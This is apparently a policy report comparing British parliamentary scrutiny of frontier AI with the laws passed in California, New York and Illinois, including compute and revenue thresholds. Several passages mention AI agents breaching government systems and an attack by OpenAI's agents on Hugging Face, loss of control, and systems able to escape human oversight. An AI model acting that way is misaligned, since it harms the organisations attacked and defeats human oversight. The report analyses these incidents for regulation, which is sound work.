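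Irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Once thousands of people have downloaded those files, an order to withdraw the model would achieve little, so any check has to come earlier. The committee points out that Chinese companies are producing a growing number of these models, and that most developers of the most advanced systems are based in the United States or China. British law therefore has the least control over the releases that would be hardest to undo. Parliament could regulate British businesses that use a foreign open-weight model, but it could not stop a developer in China from publishing one.

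#### Five approaches and a new regulator

The committee does not think any one kind of law would be enough, and suggests that Britain may need to combine five approaches. The most familiar is targeted legislation for known risks, such as requiring developers to report certain incidents. Such rules are clear, but lawmakers have to foresee the risk.

A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm would be broader. British workplace safety law already imposes a roughly similar duty on employers, who must do what is reasonably practicable to protect people, even where no regulation mentions the particular machine. Such a duty could cover AI dangers that nobody had thought of when the Act passed. But it would leave developers less sure what they had to do, at least until a regulator issued guidance or courts decided some cases.

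The committee's digital rights framework, which has much in common with the human rights committee's proposals, would give protections and remedies to people harmed by AI. It would do little about a catastrophe in which compensation came too late. Criminalizing the misuse of models could deter people who want to use AI to hurt others, but it would not deal with loss of control, where an AI agent does damage that no human intended. The last approach, international cooperation and a convention on AI safety, is the only one that directly addresses developers beyond Britain's reach, but it depends on other governments agreeing.

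The committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from AISI. Separation could help AISI because it learns a good deal from engineers who talk to it freely, and they might say less if it could fine their employer. But the new regulator would need its own technical staff or would have to rely on AISI's findings. If it relied on AISI, companies might start treating the institute as the regulator's investigator anyway.

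Within about nine weeks, two parliamentary committees had asked for an AI bill and a new regulator, but for different purposes. Ministers could try to satisfy both committees with one large bill, but in 2025 the plan to combine safety with copyright helped to delay both. A short bill on frontier AI would probably pass sooner, though it would leave most of the human rights committee's complaints unanswered.

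By convention, the government has two months to reply to a select committee, which gives it until about the middle of January 2027.

### Letters, questions and debates

Individual members and committee chairs can press for answers much faster than an inquiry. On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. It also asked why Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI.

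Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to Parliament about the summer's incidents. The letter of Friday 4 September probably didn't prompt it, since departments rarely prepare such statements over a weekend and the break-in was already major news. The letter was probably more useful for putting specific questions on the record, with a deadline of 18 September and a promise to publish any reply.

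Read as a series, ministers' answers to parliamentary questions show the frontier AI bill disappearing, although ministers did not announce in any of them that they had dropped it. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that she could not confirm the timing of an AI bill but would keep Parliament updated, which still left room for one, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). In May 2026 an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could pose risks on a par with nuclear weapons. He talked first about the rules that apply to AI at the point of use, then about new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). When peers asked about AI legislation again on 16 July, the minister's opening answer was about a "regulation for growth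 Bill" and AISI, according to the Lords record *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026).

Debates give members more time to make an argument. In December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where they do not vote. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, said regulators can audit a service provided by a human but lack comparable ways to enforce the rules when an AI tool provides it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

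Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was due to use a debate on 26 October 2026 to call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). He was due to lead another debate, in time reserved for backbenchers, on 19 November, the day after *Guardrails for growth* appeared. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. That may be right if the October debate took place elsewhere or was formally about something else, but MPs had discussed the subject before.

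Lake cited both incidents that the companies had disclosed and AI agents' breaches of government systems in Australia and the United States. He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. Burnham set out a plan for the G20 eleven days later, but he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of its agenda. Lake asked the government to change its policy and introduce binding rules, but it had still not promised any by early December.

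### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wrote his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill and introduced it in November 2023, three weeks after the Bletchley summit.

The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators. It would have checked that those regulators took account of AI, looked for gaps between their powers and accredited independent auditors. Ministers would have had to make regulations requiring any business that developed, deployed or used AI to appoint a responsible officer. Anyone training an AI system would have had to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they had used.

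The bill set no threshold for the most capable models and gave nobody the power to delay a release, so it was not a frontier AI law. Read literally, it would have required a hairdresser with a booking chatbot to appoint an AI officer. It would not have stopped a frontier developer that had appointed one from releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Its strength was coordination, and it would have been more useful against the patchy oversight that the human rights committee later described than against the dangers AISI tests for.

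The Lords passed Holmes's bill on 10 May 2024. Twelve days later Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill fell when that Parliament ended, before MPs had debated it. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, under a Labour government that had promised its own bill. It had not become law when the session ended in spring 2026, and a private member's bill cannot carry over into the next session.

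Holmes continued the argument with a short Lords debate on 4 June 2026. He called for a bill applying common principles across every sector, and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on how far the government's approach had drifted from public attitudes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Another peer supported a fairly short law giving existing regulators a duty to adopt such principles, but warned against repeating the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

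Neither the Conservatives nor Labour adopted the proposed AI Authority. But the bill gave supporters of regulation a text to discuss while the government had none, and it may have helped keep the Lords debating the subject. Other backbench proposals, including Sobel's proposed ban and an amendment for emergency shutdown powers, are much closer to frontier regulation.

### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

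The strongest evidence of recent influence is the prime minister's appearance on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees. Burnham told the committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*) and set out his four guardrails. Byrne, who was questioning him, said the guardrails echoed many of the principles in his own committee's report. He repeats the point in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), above a transcript of the exchange.

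The guardrails on incident reporting and independent checks both match items on the committee's list of gaps. Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories. But when Byrne asked about his conversations with the companies, Burnham said his intervention had come from AISI, talks with leading developers, including Anthropic, and conversations with other leaders. He did not mention the committee's report. AISI's letter had reached him only the day before, so it cannot explain everything he announced, but he said he had been taking advice for some time.

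Burnham's guardrails included no statutory access to models, no power to halt deployment, no new liability and no protection for whistleblowers. He adopted the parts of the committee's agenda that ministers can pursue by persuasion and diplomacy, and left out those that would need an Act. The committee may have helped shape the discussion, but it has not yet changed the government's position on legislation. No one can show that the committee brought about the clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is the closest thing to new law so far.

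The hearing's one clear effect was to give Burnham an occasion to read out AISI's warning and promise to publish the letter the same afternoon, which made it much harder for his ministers to play down the risk later. Byrne also used the hearing to raise with the prime minister Anthropic's redaction of evidence that an outside evaluator had published about the company, though only Anthropic can decide to release the missing material.

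### The limits of scrutiny

Committees can formally order people in Britain to attend, but not people who stay abroad, and most of the people who decide how to train and release frontier models work in the United States. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined repeated invitations from a Commons committee investigating disinformation. In October 2026 all four companies invited by the business committee accepted, but at least three sent policy executives. These executives can explain a company's position, but they are less likely to know why a particular test environment failed or to be able to promise that the company will delay a release.

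Limited expertise also constrains MPs, few of whom could judge for themselves whether a company's evaluation was sound. They can use briefings by House of Commons Library specialists, such as Rough's, and appoint advisers, as the human rights committee did with the law professor Karen Yeung. The best British expertise on frontier models is in AISI, which is part of the Cabinet Office. When AISI's director gave evidence in October alongside the department's most senior official, MPs were therefore relying on the government's own experts to help them scrutinise the government.

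Inquiries also move more slowly than AI develops. The science committee's inquiry took about 19 months, and the government it had been scrutinizing then lost the general election. The human rights committee conceded that no report could keep pace with AI, and noted many developments since it stopped taking evidence. The business committee has tried to adapt by keeping its inquiry open indefinitely, and plans to publish short reports, return to unanswered questions and track what happens to its recommendations. This should make it harder for ministers to accept a proposal and then quietly drop it, as happened with the frontier bill, although they can still refuse it openly.

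Hearings in a US state legislature, by contrast, are usually about a particular bill. The committee's members vote on whether the bill goes forward, often after demanding amendments, so a company that dislikes a clause has a strong reason to attend and say exactly what it wants changed. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes to S.B. 1047, the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the provision that would have created a new state agency.

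State hearings often uncover less than Commons committee hearings. In California, a committee may allow each side two main witnesses with a few minutes apiece, while other supporters and opponents give little more than their names and positions. Kokotajlo and Adler had much more time before the Commons committee to describe how an AI company works from the inside. But state committee members can amend a bill on the day of the hearing, and witnesses know this when they testify.

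## How California, New York and Illinois passed frontier AI laws

Governor Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047 in September 2024, despite amendments made in August. The laws later passed in California, New York and Illinois required less of developers than S.B. 1047 would have, and much of the text of the New York and Illinois laws came from California's.

### S.B. 1047 and the veto

S.B. 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including writing a safety plan and being able to shut down any model under their control. It would also have put some duties on the companies that supplied their computing power. The attorney general could have sued if a developer broke the law and its model did serious damage. The final text would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing state agency, instead of the new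 agency that legislators had dropped, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

The bill divided AI researchers and the industry. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI; the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; and Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic won amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have threatened California's place as a hub of innovation.

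In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

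The complaint about size was probably not decisive, because the law Newsom signed a year later also singles out the biggest models. That law differed from the earlier bill in how much it required of their developers.

His point about context resembles the reasoning of the 2023 British white paper and has the same weakness, because someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs only an ordinary chat window.

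Wiener remarked that Newsom, in his veto message, had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener said that the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and seldom served the public well. Still, Newsom had conceded that a law was needed and asked for evidence, so Wiener knew what a second attempt would require.

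### The working group and S.B. 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three people led the resulting working group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed S.B. 1047. Bengio, who had supported the bill, helped review the group's draft in March 2025.

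The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June 2025. The report recommended that developers be more open about their safety practices, governments collect reports of incidents, outside experts evaluate models, and the law protect whistleblowers. It endorsed no particular bill, but it warned that the chance to set up effective rules might not last.

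S.B. 53 was already before the legislature as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing service. In July 2025 Wiener added transparency duties for frontier developers, but left out S.B. 1047's shutdown requirement and its liability for harm. He also added compulsory audits from 2030, but these were removed before the final vote.

Wiener followed the working group's recommendations so closely that a second veto became much harder to justify. Newsom had asked for evidence, chosen the people to assess it and received their advice, so he could no longer reject the bill on the grounds that this work hadn't been done.

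Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 in September 2025. OpenAI was more cautious and asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting equivalent federal or European commitments. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of S.B. 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. That helps explain why a company could support it: the law required little more of careful developers and held their competitors to the same rules. The law also can't be credited with all the documents that developers now publish, since some would probably have appeared anyway. But it made the practices it covers mandatory, so companies can no longer quietly abandon them.

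### New York's two RAISE Acts

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and two Republicans were among its Senate co-sponsors. When it passed the Senate on 12 June 2025, Gounardes (2025) compared its safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. Earlier drafts had included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the legislators removed them before the final vote.

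The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still stricter than S.B. 53. It barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention.

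The bill reached Hochul only in December, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). By then California had enacted S.B. 53, which gave Hochul a ready-made alternative. She opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to the California law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused to replace their text.

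The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Bores was also running for Congress, and in November 2025 a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named him as its first target.

The legislators accepted California's law as the base and bargained for changes to it.

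| | Legislature's bill, June 2025 | California's S.B. 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the largest developers | Over $100 million spent on computation for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
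| New state office with power to make rules | No | No | Yes |

In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The objection was fair for the release ban, because "unreasonable risk" has no agreed measure for frontier models and a developer could have faced a $10 million penalty for misjudging it. But vagueness does not explain why penalties were also cut for clear breaches, such as failing to report a known incident. The New York Law Journal attributes her softer approach to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties.

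The sponsors also won small changes in wording. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" various risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company can describe an approach in general terms, so New York's attorney general should find it easier than California's to challenge a vague plan.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws. The agreed changes needed a separate bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which she signed on 27 March 2026. It repeals the June text and substitutes the negotiated one, with effect from 1 January 2027. The stricter June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, about a week before she signed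 its replacement, so it may have been formally in force for a short time.

Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, while the New York Law Journal said it went no further in substance than California's. The Journal's verdict seems too harsh, because the new office can add reporting and publication requirements without going back to the legislature, and it sits in the Department of Financial Services, a state regulator with long experience of enforcing cybersecurity rules. Until the office adds requirements, New York's main advances on California are faster incident reports and higher penalties for repeat violations. The legislature's June bill had no such office, so on this point the negotiation left Gounardes and Bores with a stronger law than the bill they had passed.

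### Illinois's S.B. 315

S.B. 315 began in January 2025 as a bill making technical changes to a predatory lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Legislators later replaced its contents with a frontier AI law. Illinois lawmakers often reuse bills this way, which saves time because the bill has already completed some of the required stages. An MP could not do the same at Westminster, where amendments must stay within a bill's scope.

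Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored S.B. 315 in the Senate, had filed a separate frontier bill in February 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) followed California closely, even proposing a public computing service called ILCompute, which S.B. 315 left out.

The Illinois Senate passed S.B. 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May 2026. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to its annual independent audits, saying that private firms would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the audits.

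Legislators kept the audits but amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audit rule. The changes clarified who could act as an auditor and how developers could protect confidential material. Legislators also postponed the main duties by a year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but does not require large developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

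The last of the three laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, borrows from both earlier ones. It includes California's whistleblower protections, which New York had left out, and California's softer wording, which requires developers to describe how they "approach" risks. The 72-hour deadline, the $3 million maximum for repeat violations, and the requirement that large developers file a statement identifying their owners and help pay for oversight come from New York. Illinois therefore has the strictest checks on whether a company follows its plan, but New York requires a more detailed plan.

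Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the Daily Herald, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 in 2024, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that it endorsed S.B. 315 as one of the strongest frontier safety laws. It surely did so partly because the later bill posed less of a threat to it. By 2026 OpenAI also had to comply with California's law and prepare for New York's, so a third similar law added fairly little work apart from the audit. Supporting it may also have helped keep other states from writing different laws.

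Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. No fourth state had passed a frontier AI law when AEI published its comparison in October 2026, though Michigan and Massachusetts had bills that also centered on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS.

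### Why the states legislated and the UK did not

One explanation is that a single state legislator can carry a bill to a final vote, while at Westminster ministers control the parliamentary timetable. The experience of the bills' sponsors fits this explanation. Wiener's bill failed in 2024, and he had another on the governor's desk a year later. Gounardes and Bores passed a bill that their governor did not want. Lord Holmes was about as persistent, but his AI bill passed only one House and never received a vote in the other.

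However, none of these state legislators enacted a law against a governor's wishes. Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, and California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades. Hochul removed the release ban from the RAISE Act and cut its penalties by 90%. Legislators' power to carry a bill helps explain why these states have frontier laws at all, but the governors strongly influenced what was in them.

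The sponsors' main advantage was that they could force a decision. Once S.B. 1047 reached Newsom, it would become law unless he vetoed it by a deadline. He vetoed it, but he had to give his reasons in public, and in doing so he conceded that some law was needed and set up the group whose report later helped Wiener. British ministers had no such deadline, and they let the bill they had promised in 2024 slip from one session to the next without voting against anything.

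Lack of time does not explain why ministers failed to act. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons in 2024, and the Lords can delay a government bill but can rarely stop one. The government could have introduced a short frontier bill in its first year and almost certainly passed it. Procedure kept backbenchers from legislating without ministers, but ministers held back because they prioritised investment and good relations with Washington, and because they tied AI safety to the dispute over copyright.

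Relations with Washington probably matter most here. Governors do not negotiate trade agreements, and a Democrat in a heavily Democratic state can benefit politically from a quarrel with Trump over AI. When Hochul announced her agreement on the RAISE Act, she said that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", and Pritzker was nearly as blunt. A British prime minister who wants trade terms and access to American models has much more to lose from such a quarrel. The states did take some risk, because Trump's order threatened them with lawsuits, but they could expect to defend themselves in American courts.

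**Industry support** made the later state bills easier to pass. It explains less well why Britain differed, because a British law modeled on S.B. 53 would have required companies to do much the same as they were already doing for California. Ministers never proposed such a law. They considered a bill that would have compelled developers to submit models for testing, which none of the three states requires. If they had proposed a disclosure law, Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI might have supported it by late 2025.

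**The presence of AI companies** gave California unusual leverage and Newsom a reason for caution. Newsom noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But a legislature evidently does not need the laboratories on its territory, since Illinois is not a center of frontier development and passed the only law with compulsory audits. California's example probably mattered more to Illinois, because it provided a tested text, which British ministers could also have borrowed, and evidence that companies would not leave because of the law.

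Procedure also does not fully explain the differences among US states. Legislators in nearly every state can introduce bills and bring them to a vote without the governor's permission, yet only three states had passed frontier AI laws by October 2026. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three, but they also did in Massachusetts, which had not passed one. Along with the procedural rules, determined sponsors and willing governors helped the three states pass their laws.

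Even so, the rules probably made a difference in Britain. If Holmes's bill, or a more focused one on frontier models, had been guaranteed a final vote in the Commons, Labour could have used its majority to defeat it. But Labour MPs would then have had to vote against AI regulation soon after winning an election on a promise of binding rules. Ministers might well have preferred to do what Hochul did and offer the sponsor a weaker text they could accept.

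## Which developers and models the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A large frontier developer is a company that trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. British proposals tend to define AI systems by what they can do, or by the services that use them, and to leave the details to ministers.

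| Text | Test for the model or system | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million, or a smaller model derived from one of these at a cost of over $5 million | Over $100 million spent in total on training frontier models |
| The three state laws | Over 10^26 operations, including later training | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heaviest duties |
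| Draft of Alex Sobel's bill | Ability to defeat or evade the British state | None |
| UK cyber security rules | Use in an essential or digital service | Varies by service |

### Computation, revenue and capability

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough guide to ability, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Developers can estimate it before training begins.

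California's threshold is "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, a database of AI laws. The model must also be a foundation model, which means it was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the law however much computation it used, even if it could help someone design a toxin. Newsom had complained of this kind of gap in S.B. 1047.

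The revenue test is based on what a company can afford rather than what its model can do. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Every frontier developer therefore has some basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, and only they face civil penalties for breaking these rules.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds, as does the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three sets of thresholds "materially identical". But New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

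The June version of RAISE used spending to determine which developers it covered, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the switch to revenue. Spending tracks the danger more closely than revenue does, because it measures how much a company has put into its models rather than how much it sells. But as computing gets cheaper, a spending test can stop covering equally large models. Under S.B. 1047, a model had to meet both a computation test and a cost test, so a 10^26-operation model would have dropped out of the law once training it cost less than $100 million.

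Sobel's bill defines the AI systems it covers by their capability. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, published a version as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. That version defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes almost identical wording from the introduced bill.

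Although the draft is about superintelligence, its definition does not mention intelligence. A program that was good only at hacking might qualify if it could disable police networks across the country. It would also be hard to prove that a system met the definition before it had done the damage. The draft tries to solve this by covering "precursor skills", including the ability to break into computer systems without meaningful human direction. OpenAI's agents arguably showed that skill when they attacked Hugging Face, so this provision could affect models that already exist.

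Sobel has also proposed a second definition, in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" means a system must meet all three conditions, so one that threatened only Britain might not count. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that the definition of superintelligence was still being debated, and Sobel's use of two different definitions is some evidence of that. This is a reason to be careful with a ban on superintelligence, but Parliament could still regulate models above a set amount of computation.

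Current UK cyber security regulations cover organizations according to the services they run, such as energy, transport, health and water, with a size threshold for each. A water company is covered if it supplies at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add large data centers and firms that manage other companies' IT, and it calls the organizations with duties under these rules "regulated persons". Training a very powerful model does not by itself make a company a regulated person, but a hospital trust can be one even if its only AI is a simple appointment chatbot. Ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October 2026, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation are still to follow.

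### Counting the operations

Researchers commonly estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only these "active" parameters go into the formula.

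Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

Suppose a company trains a model using 7.2 × 10^25 operations. This is 72% of the 10^26 threshold, so the model is not yet a frontier model. The company then spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. All three laws count later training, so the total is 1.12 × 10^26 and the model is now a frontier model. If they counted only the original run, it would not be one, even though the later training might be what made it good at finding software flaws.

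The company's plans also matter, because California and New York define a frontier developer as one that "has used, or intends to use" enough computation. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was a frontier developer from the day training began. If it decided on the second stage only after releasing the model, it became one when it made that decision.

The computation count can be disputed when a model is near the threshold. During reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of attempts, which takes computation even when no parameters change. The laws probably include this computation, since they count computing for reinforcement learning. They are less clear about the computation a different model used to write training text, which none of them mentions. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so the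 model in the example would have passed the EU's threshold during its first run.

### Hard cases

The clearest gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. An early print of RAISE from the New York State Senate defined the technique, and the version legislators passed covered distilled models costing more than $5 million to train, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final law follows California's definition. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* notes that this definition does not explicitly cover distilled models.

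A distilled model seems to count only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. One arguable exception is a small model made by cutting parts out of a large one and retraining the rest. That looks like a modification of an existing model, so the computation used to train the large model should probably count too. That computation probably does not count if the developer trains a new model from scratch on the large model's answers. A company that distills its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the larger model, but a rival that distills the same model may have no duties.

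A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model is in a similar position. Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations and the second company adds 10^23, enough to remove the model's safeguards. The model is still well above the threshold, but in California and New York a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computation, and the second company used only a thousandth of it. Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which leaves a little more room to argue that the original run counts, though a court would probably read it the same way as the other two. S.B. 1047 would have covered anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, but not a company that removed safeguards cheaply.

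The revenue test creates a different gap, because investment does not count as revenue. A start-up could raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and sell nothing, and it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish basic facts about the model on release, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Under the June version of RAISE, the same company would have been a large developer because of its spending. The current test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue first passed the threshold in early 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

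Counting affiliates' revenue closes part of this gap. A laboratory controlled by a big technology company must count the whole group's revenue, including sales unrelated to AI. A minority investor's revenue does not count, because the laws define an affiliate by control.

None of the three laws exempts Chinese developers. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, though an attorney general might not be able to collect a penalty from a developer in China. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it seems to cover a Chinese open-weight model running on a computer in Manhattan.

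But a Chinese model may be under the threshold anyway. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of the system that sent American technology shares down in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. V3 shows that a model can worry American companies and officials without coming close to the threshold, though newer Chinese models may use far more computation.

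The state laws deal best with a model that a company uses only internally. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, even if it never releases it. Catastrophic risk also includes risk from a model's development, storage and use, so the laws apply before a product launch. However, a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and giving it to an outside tester does not count. Large developers must instead send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the start-up with no revenue would not have to.

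### The argument over fixed numbers

When a law sets its threshold by training computation, a developer can know before training whether the law will apply. Capability tests usually happen after the model is trained, and the developer often runs them itself. Outsiders can roughly check a computation figure from the number of chips a company used and how long it ran them. A numerical threshold also gives officials little discretion, which protects developers from arbitrary decisions and makes it harder for a favored company to negotiate an exemption.

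The threshold only determines which companies must look for dangerous abilities, not which models are dangerous. Large developers must then set their own capability thresholds and explain what they will do when a model reaches one. A crude measure is reasonable for the first step if a better one follows.

Still, the 10^26 threshold will become less useful over time. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass it each year. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful did when Illinois passed its law, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary products well behind the frontier. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less computation, so dangerous models may increasingly fall below the threshold. The threshold also counts only training computation, but a developer can get much more from the same model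 afterwards by letting it reason for longer or by running hundreds of copies together.

The growing number of covered models is a smaller problem than dangerous models that fall below 10^26 operations. The revenue test keeps the expensive duties away from most small companies, but nothing in the laws makes up for missing a dangerous model. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

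### Who can change the definitions

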